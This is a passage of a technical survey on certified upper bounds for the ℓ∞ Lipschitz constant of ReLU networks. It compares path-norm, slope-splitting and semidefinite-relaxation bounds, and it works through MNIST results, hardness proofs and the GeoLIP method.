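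K* can exceed K3 by any amount. Suppose a network has one input and two hidden neurons, with the input connected only to the first neuron and the output only to the second, each with weight M. Then K* is M², but K3 is 0 because no path connects the input to the output. If no weight in a network is negative, the contributions of different paths cannot cancel. The gradient with every neuron on then has norm K3, so K3 equals the formal constant. Combettes and Pesquet (2019) proved the ℓ2 version of this result in *Lipschitz Certificates for Layered Network Structures Driven by Averaged Activation Operators*.

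K3 had already been studied under the name 1-path-norm. *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* (2020) proved that K ≤ K3 ≤ K* for one hidden layer, and *Hidden Synergy* (2024) uses the deep version of this norm as a penalty during training. For networks with several outputs, both papers add up the changes in all outputs, whereas K3 takes the largest change. The two definitions agree when there is only one output.

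### Rescaling hidden neurons

If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c, the function stays the same, because ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), but K* changes. With c = 1,000 on the first neuron of the two-neuron network, the layer norms become 2,000 and 1.001, and K* rises from 4 to 2,002. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, prove that such rescaling can make the ℓ2 norm product of any ReLU network arbitrarily large.

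K3 does not change, because every path that enters the neuron also leaves it and the factor c cancels. K3 is also the smallest norm product any rescaling can produce. No rescaling can go lower, since K3 ≤ K* for every rescaled version and K3 is the same for all of them.

The following rescaling reaches K3. Let u₀ be the vector of ones and let uᵢ = |Wᵢ| uᵢ₋₁, so that each entry of uᵢ is the sum of the absolute path products from the inputs to one neuron in layer i. We divide the incoming weights of every hidden neuron by its entry and multiply its outgoing weights by the same entry. (A neuron whose entry is 0 has constant output, so we can delete it first.) The weight from neuron l to neuron j becomes Wⱼₗ · uₗ / uⱼ. For each j, the absolute values of these weights add up to 1, because uⱼ is defined as the sum of |Wⱼₗ| uₗ over l. Every hidden layer therefore has norm 1, and the output layer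 has norm |Wₖ₊₁| uₖ, which is K3.

Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) state a similar result in *Path-SGD*, but replace the product with the largest norm in the network raised to the power of the number of layers. They wanted a training method that treats all rescaled versions of a network alike. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) uses the same kind of normalisation for networks that also contain pooling neurons.

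The best rescaling in ℓ∞ can therefore be computed in one pass through the network. In ℓ2, Kuang and colleagues search for it with a numerical optimiser. On an MNIST network, their search lowered the norm product from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds, which is more than half the improvement that ECLipsE achieved in nearly five minutes.

### Splitting the slopes: K1

K* and K3 would both remain valid if slopes could be as low as −1. Combettes and Pesquet found a way to use the fact that ReLU never decreases. They write each slope matrix as

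Dᵢ = ½(I + Zᵢ),

where I is the identity and Zᵢ is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1. An entry of Zᵢ is 1 for a neuron that is on and −1 for one that is off. With one hidden layer the gradient becomes

W₂ D₁ W₁ = ½ W₂W₁ + ½ W₂ Z₁ W₁.

The first half contains no slopes, so positive and negative weights cancel in W₂W₁ before we take its norm. Since Z₁ has norm at most 1, the formal constant is at most

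K1 = ½ (‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖).

Two hidden layers give four terms:

K1 = ¼ (‖W₃W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖ ‖W₂W₁‖ + ‖W₃‖ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖).

In general, k hidden layers give 2ᵏ terms, one for each way of choosing I or Z at every layer. Choosing I keeps the weight matrices on either side as a product inside one norm, and choosing Z puts them in separate norms. Each term is at most K*, and K1 is their average, so K1 ≤ K*. Combettes and Pesquet worked mainly in ℓ2, and Pintore and Després show that the same proof holds in every ℓp norm.

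The split into halves is the best of its kind. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, consider subtracting γz from the activation instead of z/2. For ReLU and one hidden layer this gives the bound

γ ‖W₂W₁‖ + max(γ, 1 − γ) ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖.

Raising γ from 0 to ½ moves weight from the larger norm to the smaller one, and beyond ½ both terms grow, so the minimum is at γ = ½.

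The improvement over K* is limited. One of the 2ᵏ terms is K* itself, so K1 is never below K*/2ᵏ.

### Combining the two: K4

K4 uses the same 2ᵏ terms but measures each one as K3 would, by multiplying absolute matrices instead of norms. With two hidden layers,

K4 = ¼ ( ‖W₃W₂W₁‖∞ + ‖ |W₃W₂| |W₁| ‖∞ + ‖ |W₃| |W₂W₁| ‖∞ + ‖ |W₃| |W₂| |W₁| ‖∞ ).

The path argument applies to each term, with the merged blocks as the weight matrices and the entries of Z as the slopes, so K ≤ K4. Each term is at most the corresponding term of K1, for the same reason that K3 ≤ K*. Each term is also at most K3, because merging allows cancellation, which makes every entry of |W₂W₁| at most the same entry of |W₂| |W₁|. These two comparisons complete the ordering.

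For one hidden layer and one output, K4 is the sum over inputs of the largest possible absolute partial derivative, with the neurons' slopes chosen separately for each input. The partial derivative with respect to one input is a sum of path products, each multiplied by its neuron's slope. Let P be the sum of the positive path products and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. The largest absolute derivative is max(P, N), which we get by turning on only the neurons with positive path products or only those with negative ones. The input contributes ½(|P − N| + P + N) to K4, which equals max(P, N).

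If there is only one input, K4 therefore equals the formal constant. Kuang and colleagues use the function ReLU(μx) − ReLU(λx), with μ > λ > 0, to show that knowing activation slopes are never negative can lower the best bound, in this case from μ + λ to μ. For this function, K3 is μ + λ and K4 is μ.

With more inputs, K4 is loose when the derivatives with respect to different inputs are largest under different activation patterns. In the two-neuron network, the derivatives are s₁ − s₂ and s₁ + s₂. Their absolute values are at most 1 and 2, so K4 = 3. However, the first reaches 1 only when exactly one neuron is on, and the second reaches 2 only when both are on. Under any single pattern, the absolute values sum to at most 2.

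### Direct bounds can be worse than converted ones

On the two-neuron network the bounds are:

| Bound | Value |
|---|---|
| K* | 4 |
| K3 | 4 |
| K1 | 3 |
| K4 | 3 |
| ℓ2 norm product, converted | 2.83 |
| True ℓ∞ constant | 2 |

On one two-input network where conversion from ℓ2 loses as much as possible, even the best closed-form direct bound is looser than the crudest converted one. Computing a bound directly in ℓ∞ does not guarantee a tighter result, because a direct method may lose more between the layers than conversion loses at the input.

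The difference is much larger on wide random networks. An entry of W₂W₁ is a sum of d products with random signs, where d is the number of hidden neurons, so its typical size grows like √d. The corresponding entry of |W₂| |W₁| grows like d. For Gaussian networks without activations, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) computed the ratio of the true output width to the width found by pushing a box through the layers, which in these networks gives the same result as K3. The ratio is about 0.056 at d = 500 and shrinks exponentially with depth.

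Consider a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons, one output and independent Gaussian weights. The standard deviations multiply every bound equally, so we can set them to 1. W₁ has spectral norm of about √784 + √100 = 38, and W₂ has length of about 10. The typical values are then:

| Bound | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 norm product, converted | 28 · 38 · 10 | 10,600 |
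| K3 | 784 · 100 · 0.80² | 49,900 |
| K4 | half of K3, plus half of 784 · 0.80 · 10 | 28,100 |

The factor 0.80 is the mean absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable, rounded from 0.798. K4 is 2.6 times the converted norm product.

With He initialisation, each extra hidden layer of width m multiplies K3 by about 1.13√m and the converted norm product by about 2.83. K4 is never below K3/2ᵏ, so splitting the slopes can at best halve the growth per layer, to 0.56√m. This still exceeds 2.83 at any width above about 25, so on random networks of ordinary width, K4 becomes exponentially worse than the converted norm product as depth increases.

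When the weights are sparse, the direct bound K* can instead be tighter than the bound converted from ℓ2. For the function ReLU(x₁) on 784 inputs, K* = 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant, while the converted bound is √784 = 28.

### Computing K4 without 2ᵏ terms

A network with 20 hidden layers has about a million terms in K4. For a single output there is no need to list them, because the norm of a row of non-negative numbers is just its sum, and sums can share their common parts. Let P(t, s) = Wₜ ⋯ Wₛ₊₁ be the product of the weight matrices that lead from layer s to layer t, with the input as layer 0 and the output as layer k + 1. Start with a vector q₀ of ones and compute, for t = 1, …, k + 1,

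qₜ = 2¹⁻ᵗ |P(t, 0)| q₀ + Σ 2ˢ⁻ᵗ |P(t, s)| qₛ, with the sum over s = 1, …, t − 1.

The index s is the last layer before t at which we chose Z. The value qₛ already accounts for everything before s, and each layer from s to t − 1 contributes a factor of ½. The final value qₖ₊₁ is K4. On the two-neuron network, q₁ = (2, 2) and q₂ = ½ · 2 + ½ · 4 = 3. Since P(t, s) is Wₜ times P(t − 1, s), the calculation takes k(k + 1)/2 matrix multiplications, which is 210 for 20 hidden layers, plus some matrix-vector products, which take little compute.

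LipLT, the method of Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, uses the same recursion but replaces each absolute matrix with a norm ‖P(t, s)‖ and each vector qₛ with a single number. They prove that on plain feed-forward networks it gives exactly the Combettes-Pesquet bound K1. In ℓ2 they can avoid forming the products P(t, s) by estimating each spectral norm with repeated passes of a vector forwards and backwards through the layers. They leave ℓ∞ to future work. That case is harder because row sums need the absolute value of every entry of the product, so one has to compute the entries.

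If the network has several outputs, the last step gives one K4 value per output. The largest of these is a valid bound for the whole network and never exceeds K4 as Pintore and Després define it, because they take the largest row separately in every term. For the difference between two logits, only the last weight matrix changes, so the earlier steps can be reused for every pair of classes. LipLT has the same property, and bounding the difference directly can give a much smaller bound. On an MNIST network trained with these ℓ2 bounds in its loss, the average LipLT bound for a pair of classes was 64.1 when computed on the difference and 212.7 when computed as the sum of two separate bounds. The norm product gave 266.1 on the difference.

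### Random networks and a network for x²

Pintore and Després first measured the bounds on 1,000 random networks with 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 neurons, and 3 outputs. With only 16 hidden neurons, they could try every combination of slopes and compute the formal ℓ∞ constant exactly. Each entry below is a share of K*:

| Quantity | Average | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal constant K | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.277 |
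| K4 | 0.288 | 0.160 | 0.461 |
| K1 | 0.454 | 0.370 | 0.579 |
| K3 | 0.546 | 0.290 | 0.802 |

Going by the averages, K4 is about twice the formal constant and K* about seven times. They also tested a bound by Virmaux and Scaman that maximises over the slopes of one layer at a time. Its average share was 0.326, so it was usually worse than K4. Computing it exactly takes 2ᵐ steps for a layer of m neurons.

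Combettes and Pesquet had run the same experiment in ℓ2, where the formal constant averaged 0.453 times the norm product and K1 averaged 0.670 times. K1 reduces the norm product by a larger fraction in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2. It is still further from the formal constant in ℓ∞, at about 3.2 times compared with 1.5 times in ℓ2, because the ℓ∞ norm product is much looser to begin with.

Their next test was a network whose true constant they knew. It approximates x² on the interval from 0 to 1, using the hat function g, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying g to itself r times gives a sawtooth gᵣ, and

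x² = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/16 − g₃(x)/64 − ⋯.

Each hidden layer computes one more sawtooth, and an extra neuron per layer carries the running sum. The results were:

| Hidden layers | True constant | K4 | K3 | K1 | K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.875 | 4 | 6.92 | 33 |
| 6 | 1.984 | 1.984 | 7 | 66.0 | 2,049 |

K4 is exact at every depth listed, while K* roughly quadruples with each layer. This network is unusually favourable to K4 because it has a single input, so the bound cannot be loosened by using different slopes for different inputs.

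The result also depends on how the network builds the hat. The table uses g(x) = 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x), in which exactly one neuron is on at almost every input. The formula ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2) gives the same function on the interval, but K4 then grows linearly with depth and the other bounds grow exponentially. The loss already appears with one hidden layer, where the path products are 1, −½ and 1, so K4 and the formal constant are both 2. Reaching that value requires ReLU(4x − 2) to be on while ReLU(2x) is off. No input can do this, and the true constant is still 1.5. On a similar two-input network for the product xy, all of the bounds grew exponentially with depth under both constructions.

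Like the formal constant, the closed-form bounds do not depend on whether any input produces a given combination of slopes. Kuang and colleagues give the example of a neuron ReLU(−1000y) that receives y = ReLU(1000x). Because y is never negative, the output is always 0, but K*, K3, K1 and K4 all equal a million. They also construct networks with one input and d hidden neurons where changing only the biases moves the true constant between 0 and a value proportional to d.

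### Convolution and max-pooling

A convolution is a linear map with a weight matrix, so the formulas apply to it directly. Average pooling, which replaces each small block of values with its mean, is also linear and can be merged with a neighbouring layer. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each block, is not linear. Pintore and Després handle it in two ways, both modelled on the splitting of slopes.

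Their explicit approach starts from the identity

max(a, b) = ½(a + b) + ½|a − b|.

A maximum over a 2 × 2 block takes two such steps, first along the rows and then along the columns. Their implicit approach treats the block in one step, as half the sum of all four values plus half the difference between the largest value and the sum of the other three. Both approaches have a fixed linear part and a part that depends on the input, like ½(I + Z).

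They trained three small convolutional networks on MNIST, each with two convolutions, two pooling layers and two dense layers. Network A has one average-pooling and one max-pooling layer, B has two max-pooling layers, and C is B with twice as many filters and hidden neurons. Without regularisation, the ℓ∞ bounds were:

| Network | K*, implicit | K3, implicit | K1, implicit | K4, implicit | K4, explicit |
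|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76,020 | 33,640 | 12,680 | 8,197 | 923,600 |
| B | 392,500 | 128,600 | 64,210 | 33,280 | 17,520,000 |
| C | 638,800 | 160,200 | 100,700 | 38,320 | 286,100,000 |

The implicit approach gives much smaller bounds, and even its K* is below the explicit K4. It adds no layers, so K1 and K4 have fewer terms to sum, but this cannot explain the size of the gap. In ℓ∞, each two-way maximum in the explicit approach has norm 2, which gives 4 for a 2 × 2 block, the same as in the implicit approach. By the paper's definitions, the two values of K* should therefore be equal on B and C. The reported explicit values are larger by a factor of 2,500 on B and 40,000 on C, at all three regularisation strengths tested. These factors are (5 · 10)² and (10 · 20)², the squared products of the numbers of filters in the two convolutions. It looks as if the explicit matrices added up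 values across filters, which max-pooling does not do. The gap is probably due to an implementation error, not the decomposition itself.

Both approaches also overstate the effect of max-pooling. If no value in a block changes by more than ε, neither does the maximum, so max-pooling has ℓ∞ constant 1, not 4. Using a constant of 1 for each pooling layer lowers the implicit K* of network B by a factor of 16, to about 24,500, which is already less than its K4 of 33,280. Networks A and B differ in design only in the first pooling layer, where B uses max-pooling instead of average pooling. This change raised K4 by a factor of 4.06, close to the unnecessary factor of 4.

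The same fact also lowers K3. When we run the network with absolute weights on a vector of ones, each value bounds how much one neuron can change, so at a max-pooling layer we can take the largest of the four values in a block instead of their sum. Away from the image borders, a convolution gives the same value at every position, so taking the largest divides each pooling layer's contribution by 4. K3 then falls to about 8,400 on A, 8,000 on B and 10,000 on C. On B and C this is roughly a quarter of the best bound in the table, and computing it takes a single pass through the network. Restarting the K4 recursion after each pooling layer would lower these values further, but by no more than half, because only the two dense layers have a ReLU and no max-pooling between them.

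Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, also lowered all of these bounds. At the strongest setting, K4 on network B fell from 33,280 to 2,294. Test accuracy across the three networks was 95% to 97% at that setting, compared with 97% to 98% without weight decay. For an image with a logit margin of 10, a bound of 2,294 on each logit certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0022, which is less than one of the 255 brightness steps. With the pooling correction, K3 on the same network is about 390, which certifies a radius of 0.013, or a little over three steps.

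## Bounds from semidefinite relaxation

K4 is loose because it allows a different activation pattern for each input coordinate. The formal constant uses one pattern for all of them, and finding the worst pattern is a hard combinatorial problem even with one hidden layer. A semidefinite relaxation of this problem gives an upper bound on the formal constant. Wang and colleagues, who named the formal constant, built a tool called GeoLIP that uses this approach.

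### One pattern for all inputs

Take a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of d neurons and one output. Let A be the n × d matrix of path products, so that Aᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to neuron j times the output weight of neuron j. If yⱼ is the slope of neuron j, the gradient is Ay, and the formal constant is

K = max ‖Ay‖₁ over all y with entries between 0 and 1.

The ℓ1 norm is convex, and a convex function on a cube is largest at a corner, so we only need to check slopes of 0 and 1. For the two-neuron network, A has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and K is 2.

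We can rewrite the problem using signs alone. The absolute value of a number is the larger of the number and its negative, so ‖Ay‖₁ is the largest value of Σ zᵢ(Ay)ᵢ over signs zᵢ = ±1. Each slope can also be written as yⱼ = (1 + rⱼ)/2 for a sign rⱼ. This gives

K = ½ max Σ Aᵢⱼ zᵢ (rⱼ + r₀), where the sum is over all i and j and the maximum is over all signs zᵢ, rⱼ and r₀.

Strictly, r₀ should be 1. Allowing −1 changes nothing, because flipping every sign at once leaves the sum unchanged.

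The ∞-to-1 norm of a matrix M is the largest value of ‖Mv‖₁ over all v with ‖v‖∞ ≤ 1, and it is again attained at a corner, where every entry of v is ±1. So K is half the ∞-to-1 norm of the matrix formed by appending the sum of A's columns to A as an extra column. In the example, this matrix has rows (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 2), and its ∞-to-1 norm is 4, so K = 2.

### Hardness

The Max-Cut problem is to divide a graph's nodes into two groups so that the total weight of the edges between the groups is as large as possible. Computing an ∞-to-1 norm is a similar problem, in which each row and column of the matrix is a node and is assigned a sign that gives its group. An entry counts positively if its row and column are in the same group and negatively otherwise. Alon and Naor used a reduction from Max-Cut in 2004 to prove that computing the norm is MAXSNP-hard, so unless P = NP, there is some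 factor above 1 within which no polynomial-time algorithm can always approximate it.

Wang and colleagues prove the same for the formal ℓ∞ constant. They take any matrix and construct a network whose formal constant is twice the matrix's cut norm, the largest absolute sum of entries in any submatrix. A shorter construction also works. The function

f(x) = |w₁·x| + … + |wₘ·x|

is a ReLU network with two neurons per term, because |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). Its gradients have the form ±w₁ ± … ± wₘ, so its formal constant is the ∞-to-1 norm of the matrix with columns w₁, …, wₘ. An algorithm for formal constants would therefore compute every ∞-to-1 norm.

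The true constant of this network is just as hard to compute, because it equals the formal one. The gradients possible with slopes between 0 and 1 form a convex polytope. The ℓ1 norm is largest at a corner of this polytope, and every corner is the actual gradient at some input.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, in the ℓ∞ norm and every other ℓp norm. The paper also notes that with two hidden layers, even approximating the constant within any factor is NP-hard.

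The formal constant can be computed exactly for networks with few inputs. Once we fix the signs zᵢ, the best slope for neuron j is 1 if Σ zᵢAᵢⱼ is positive and 0 otherwise. It is therefore enough to try all 2ⁿ choices of the zᵢ, however many neurons there are, though this is infeasible for an MNIST image with 784 inputs. For networks with one hidden layer and no negative output weights, the true and formal ℓ∞ constants coincide, so the search finds both. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) proves that no similar shortcut exists for ℓp norms with p strictly between 1 and ∞, under a standard conjecture about the difficulty of satisfiability problems.

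### From signs to unit vectors

The relaxation replaces every sign with a unit vector, in a space of any dimension, and every product of two signs with a dot product:

S = ½ max Σ Aᵢⱼ zᵢ·(rⱼ + r₀), over all unit vectors zᵢ, rⱼ and r₀.

Signs are unit vectors in one dimension, so S is at least K. The dot products between all these vectors form a positive semidefinite matrix with n + d + 1 rows and ones on its diagonal, and every such matrix comes from some set of unit vectors. The objective is linear in the matrix entries, so this is an SDP, and a solver can find its global optimum. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang had already used an equivalent SDP in 2018 to train robust networks.

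For the two-neuron network we can solve the relaxed problem by hand. The best choice of each zᵢ points along the vector it multiplies, so S is the maximum of

½ ‖r₁ − r₂‖ + ½ ‖r₁ + r₂ + 2r₀‖.

If r₁ and r₂ lie in a plane with r₀, at an angle θ on either side of it, the expression becomes sin θ + (1 + cos θ). Its maximum is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, at θ = 45°, where the first term is about 0.71 and the second about 1.71. With signs instead of vectors, the maximum is only 2. If r₁ and r₂ are equal signs, the first term is 0 and the second is at most 2. If they are opposite, both terms are 1.

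The SDP is the first direct method so far that beats the converted bound of 2.83 on this network.

### Grothendieck's guarantee

Grothendieck's inequality limits how much the vectors can gain. For any matrix M, replacing signs with unit vectors raises the maximum of Σ Mᵢⱼ zᵢrⱼ by at most a constant factor K_G, regardless of the size of the matrix. The inequality comes from functional analysis, and *Community detection in sparse networks via Grothendieck's inequality* (2014) uses it to analyse a semidefinite relaxation for finding groups in graphs. Nobody knows the exact value of K_G, but it is below 1.783. Applying the inequality to A with its extra column gives

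K ≤ S ≤ 1.783 K.

The factor of 1.78 comes from a proof by Krivine. He turns the vectors back into signs by cutting the space in half with a random plane through the origin and giving each vector the sign +1 or −1 according to its side. The average product of two such signs is not proportional to the dot product of the original vectors, so he first transforms the vectors to make it proportional. The average product of the signs for zᵢ and rⱼ is then 0.561 times their original dot product, so the average value of the sign problem is 0.561 S. Some choice of signs does at least as well as the average, so K is at least 0.561 S, which means S is at most about 1.78 K.

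In the two-neuron example, rounding works without the transformation. Vectors 45° apart receive the same sign with probability ¾, so the product of their signs averages ½. The terms then sum to 2 on average. No choice of signs exceeds 2, so every random cut recovers the formal constant.

A better worst-case factor is unlikely. Raghavendra and Steurer proved that if the unique games conjecture from complexity theory is true, approximating the ∞-to-1 norm within a factor smaller than K_G is NP-hard. Every ∞-to-1 norm is the formal constant of some network, so the same hardness result applies to formal constants. Wang and colleagues show that the corresponding factor in ℓ2 is √(π/2), about 1.25, so the ℓ2 relaxation has the better guarantee before its bound is converted to ℓ∞.

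The guarantee concerns only the formal constant. If no input produces the worst pattern, S can exceed the true constant by more than 1.783.

### The dual program

A certified bound must stay valid when the solver stops early. An unfinished maximisation gives a value below S, which may also be below K. The dual program avoids this problem because every feasible solution gives an upper bound.

As in LipSDP, Δx is the difference between two inputs, and the changes aⱼ and bⱼ before and after each ReLU satisfy bⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ) ≥ 0. Dividing all the changes by ‖Δx‖∞ keeps these constraints true, so we can assume that |Δxᵢ| ≤ 1 for every i. Suppose we find a number L and non-negative multipliers μᵢ and tⱼ such that

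2L − 2Δf − Σ μᵢ(1 − Δxᵢ²) − 2 Σ tⱼbⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ) ≥ 0

for every choice of Δx and the bⱼ. For a real pair of inputs both sums are non-negative, so Δf is at most L. Finding the smallest L is again an SDP, and Wang and colleagues show that its optimum is S.

Each tⱼ enforces the slope limits of one neuron, as in LipSDP, and each μᵢ enforces the limit on one input coordinate. Input i contributes the length of ½ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(rⱼ + r₀) to S. At the optimum, μᵢ equals this contribution, so the μᵢ add up to the bound.

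For the two-neuron network, the best multipliers are t₁ = t₂ = 1/√2, μ₁ = 1/√2 and μ₂ = 1 + 1/√2. The two μᵢ are the 0.71 and 1.71 found above. With L = 1 + √2, the left side of the condition equals

(1/√2)(Δx₁ − b₁ − b₂)² + (1 + 1/√2)(Δx₂ − (√2 − 1)(b₁ − b₂))² + (√2 − 1)(b₁ − b₂ − 1 − √2)²,

which is never negative. This proves the bound of 2.41 without a solver.

### More hidden layers

The dual extends directly to deeper networks. Each neuron gets its own constraint and its own tⱼ, and each layer's aⱼ are weighted sums of the previous layer's bⱼ. The multipliers μᵢ still appear only at the input. Wang and colleagues point out that the same construction covers skip connections, as well as other activations whose slopes lie in a known range.

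Grothendieck's guarantee does not carry over to networks with two hidden layers, where the formal constant is a maximum over products of three sets of variables instead of two. No one knows whether an efficient algorithm can approximate general problems of this kind within a constant factor. Networks produce only a special class of these problems, but it is also unknown whether GeoLIP has a guarantee for all deep networks.

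The SDP bound is at most K4 at any depth. The constraint bⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ) ≥ 0 is equivalent to |2bⱼ − aⱼ| ≤ |aⱼ|, so bⱼ is half of aⱼ plus half of some quantity no larger than aⱼ in absolute value. This is the splitting of slopes behind K4. The derivation of K4 uses only this splitting, the limits on the inputs and the triangle inequality, which all still hold when the relaxation replaces the numbers Δxᵢ, aⱼ and bⱼ with vectors. The SDP bound is therefore also at most K1, K3 and K*.

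### Why the direct SDP is never worse than converted LipSDP

On wide random networks, K4 is looser than the converted norm product, so being below K4 does not settle the comparison with conversion. We can settle it by forcing all the μᵢ to equal a single number μ. The sum over inputs becomes nμ − μ‖Δx‖₂². If we write c for 2L − nμ, the dual condition is

c − 2Δf + μ‖Δx‖₂² − 2 Σ tⱼbⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ) ≥ 0.

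Now multiply Δx and all the bⱼ by a number s. The first term stays the same, the second grows with s, and the others grow with s². A quadratic in s is non-negative for every s only if its discriminant is not positive, which here means

c · (μ‖Δx‖₂² − 2 Σ tⱼbⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ)) ≥ (Δf)².

This is the LipSDP condition with ρ = cμ and neuron weights c·tⱼ. Let √ρ* be the LipSDP bound. Suitable weights exist exactly when cμ is at least ρ*, so the task is to minimise 2L = nμ + c subject to cμ = ρ*. The sum of two numbers with a fixed product is smallest when they are equal. Both are then √(nρ*), and

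L = √n · √ρ*.

With equal multipliers, the direct program therefore gives exactly the converted LipSDP bound. The full program also allows unequal multipliers, so its bound is never worse. The argument holds for networks of any depth.

Geometrically, the multipliers μᵢ replace the box |Δxᵢ| ≤ 1 with the ellipsoid Σ μᵢΔxᵢ² ≤ Σ μᵢ, which contains the box and touches its corners. Equal multipliers give the ball of radius √n used to convert ℓ2 bounds. In the LipDiff paper, Wang and colleagues write LipSDP in this form with a single multiplier and a ball of radius 1. The direct SDP instead chooses the ellipsoid that gives the smallest bound for the network. On the two-neuron network, the ball of radius √n gives a bound of 2.83 and the best ellipsoid gives 2.41.

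The optimal multipliers also limit how much the direct SDP can gain. At the optimum Σ μᵢ = L, so c = 2L − Σ μᵢ is also L. Raising every μᵢ to the largest one, μₘₐₓ, gives a valid LipSDP certificate with ρ = L·μₘₐₓ. Therefore

converted bound / direct bound ≤ √(μₘₐₓ / average μᵢ).

Unequal multipliers help most when a few inputs account for most of the bound. The direct bound can be half the converted one only if at least one input contributes four times the average. In the extreme case, ReLU(x₁), the direct SDP and K* are both exact, while the converted bound is too large by the full factor of √n. Pixels with zero weight get a multiplier of 0 and add nothing to the direct bound, but they still count toward n in the converted bound.

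### Networks with one hidden layer on MNIST

Wang and colleagues trained fully connected MNIST networks to at least 92% test accuracy and bounded the Lipschitz constant of the output for the digit 8. They compared GeoLIP with the norm product and with LiPopt-2, the second-degree version of Latorre and colleagues' polynomial method. They used the largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs as a lower bound. On the two smallest networks, they also found the formal constant by exhaustive search.

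| Hidden neurons | Formal constant | Sampled lower bound | Direct SDP | LiPopt-2 | Norm product K* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 134.76 | 134.76 | 142.19 | 180.38 | 411.90 |
| 16 | 175.24 | 175.24 | 185.18 | 259.44 | 578.54 |
| 64 | – | 253.89 | 287.60 | 510.00 | 1,207.70 |
| 128 | – | 266.22 | 346.27 | 780.46 | 2,004.34 |
| 256 | – | 306.98 | 425.04 | 1,011.65 | 2,697.38 |

The true constant lies between the sampled value and the formal constant. On the two smallest networks these are equal, so the true constant has the same value, and the SDP bound is about 6% above it. With 256 neurons, the SDP bound is at most 38% above the true constant.

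The maximisation and its dual gave identical values, but the dual took longer. With 16 neurons, the average time per output was 22.3 seconds for the maximisation and 28.1 for the dual. With 256 neurons, the times were 70.9 and 976 seconds. LiPopt-2 took 1,572 seconds on the 16-neuron network and 2,690 on the largest. Exhaustive search took 4.8 seconds with 16 neurons, but each extra neuron doubles the number of patterns it must check.

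The paper's appendix also gives ℓ2 bounds for networks of the same five sizes, so we can compare direct and converted bounds. According to the *GeoLIP* documentation, the script trains and saves each network once, then loads the saved weights and computes the bound for each digit in either norm. The paper reports the value for the digit 8, so the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ bounds should be for the same network and output. Converting an ℓ2 bound to ℓ∞ multiplies it by √784 = 28.

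| Hidden neurons | Direct SDP | LipSDP (ℓ2) | Converted LipSDP | Converted / direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 142.19 | 6.531 | 182.9 | 1.29 |
| 16 | 185.18 | 8.801 | 246.4 | 1.33 |
| 64 | 287.60 | 12.573 | 352.0 | 1.22 |
| 128 | 346.27 | 15.205 | 425.7 | 1.23 |
| 256 | 425.04 | 18.590 | 520.5 | 1.22 |

The converted bound is 1.22 to 1.33 times as large as the direct one. This ratio is far below the worst case of 28 and close to the ratio of 1.25 for a gradient with independent Gaussian entries.

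For the two smallest networks, the looseness of the converted bounds comes almost entirely from the conversion. Exhaustive search gives formal ℓ2 constants of 6.527 and 8.799, so LipSDP is within 0.1% of the best possible value. Converting these exact constants to ℓ∞ would still overstate the formal ℓ∞ constants by factors of 1.36 and 1.41. The direct SDP avoids the conversion but is itself about 6% loose, so it removes most of the overestimate.

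In Wang and colleagues' results for networks with one hidden layer, the converted LipSDP bound is tighter than the bound from LiPopt-2, a direct method, on every network except the smallest. With 256 neurons, it is about half as large. On the 256-neuron network, even the converted ℓ2 norm product, at 1,000, is slightly below the LiPopt-2 bound and far below the direct norm product of 2,697. Wang and colleagues, citing Latorre and colleagues, write that converted bounds are too loose to be useful in practice, but these results don't support that claim for networks with one hidden layer.

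Conversion also takes less computation. With 256 neurons, the maximisation form of the ℓ2 SDP took 4.1 seconds, compared with 70.9 for its ℓ∞ counterpart. The ℓ2 matrix has 257 rows, one for each neuron and one for a constant, while the ℓ∞ matrix also has a row for each pixel, for a total of 1,041.

### Deeper networks

On deeper networks with 64 neurons per layer, GeoLIP's advantage over the direct norm product is enormous, but its bounds are further from the sampled values:

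| Hidden layers | Sampled lower bound | Direct SDP | Norm product K* | SDP time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 311.88 | 529.42 | 9,024 | 121 |
| 6 | 1,168.8 | 5,156.5 | 1.42 × 10⁷ | 284 |
| 7 | 1,130.6 | 8,327.2 | 8.24 × 10⁷ | 330 |

The ratio of the SDP bound to the sampled value grows from 1.7 to 7.4. Part of this growth may come from slack in the SDP, and part from the gap between the formal and true constants. Sampling also probably misses the largest gradients. These results can't separate the three causes.

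The paper has no ℓ2 values for these deeper networks. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) compare direct and converted bounds for deeper networks in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations*. Their networks use MaxMin, which sorts the neurons' values in pairs, instead of ReLU. Their ℓ∞ program also has one multiplier per input, so the proof above applies to it. On 13 MNIST networks with 1 to 17 hidden layers, the converted bound was 1.7 to 3.5 times the direct one.

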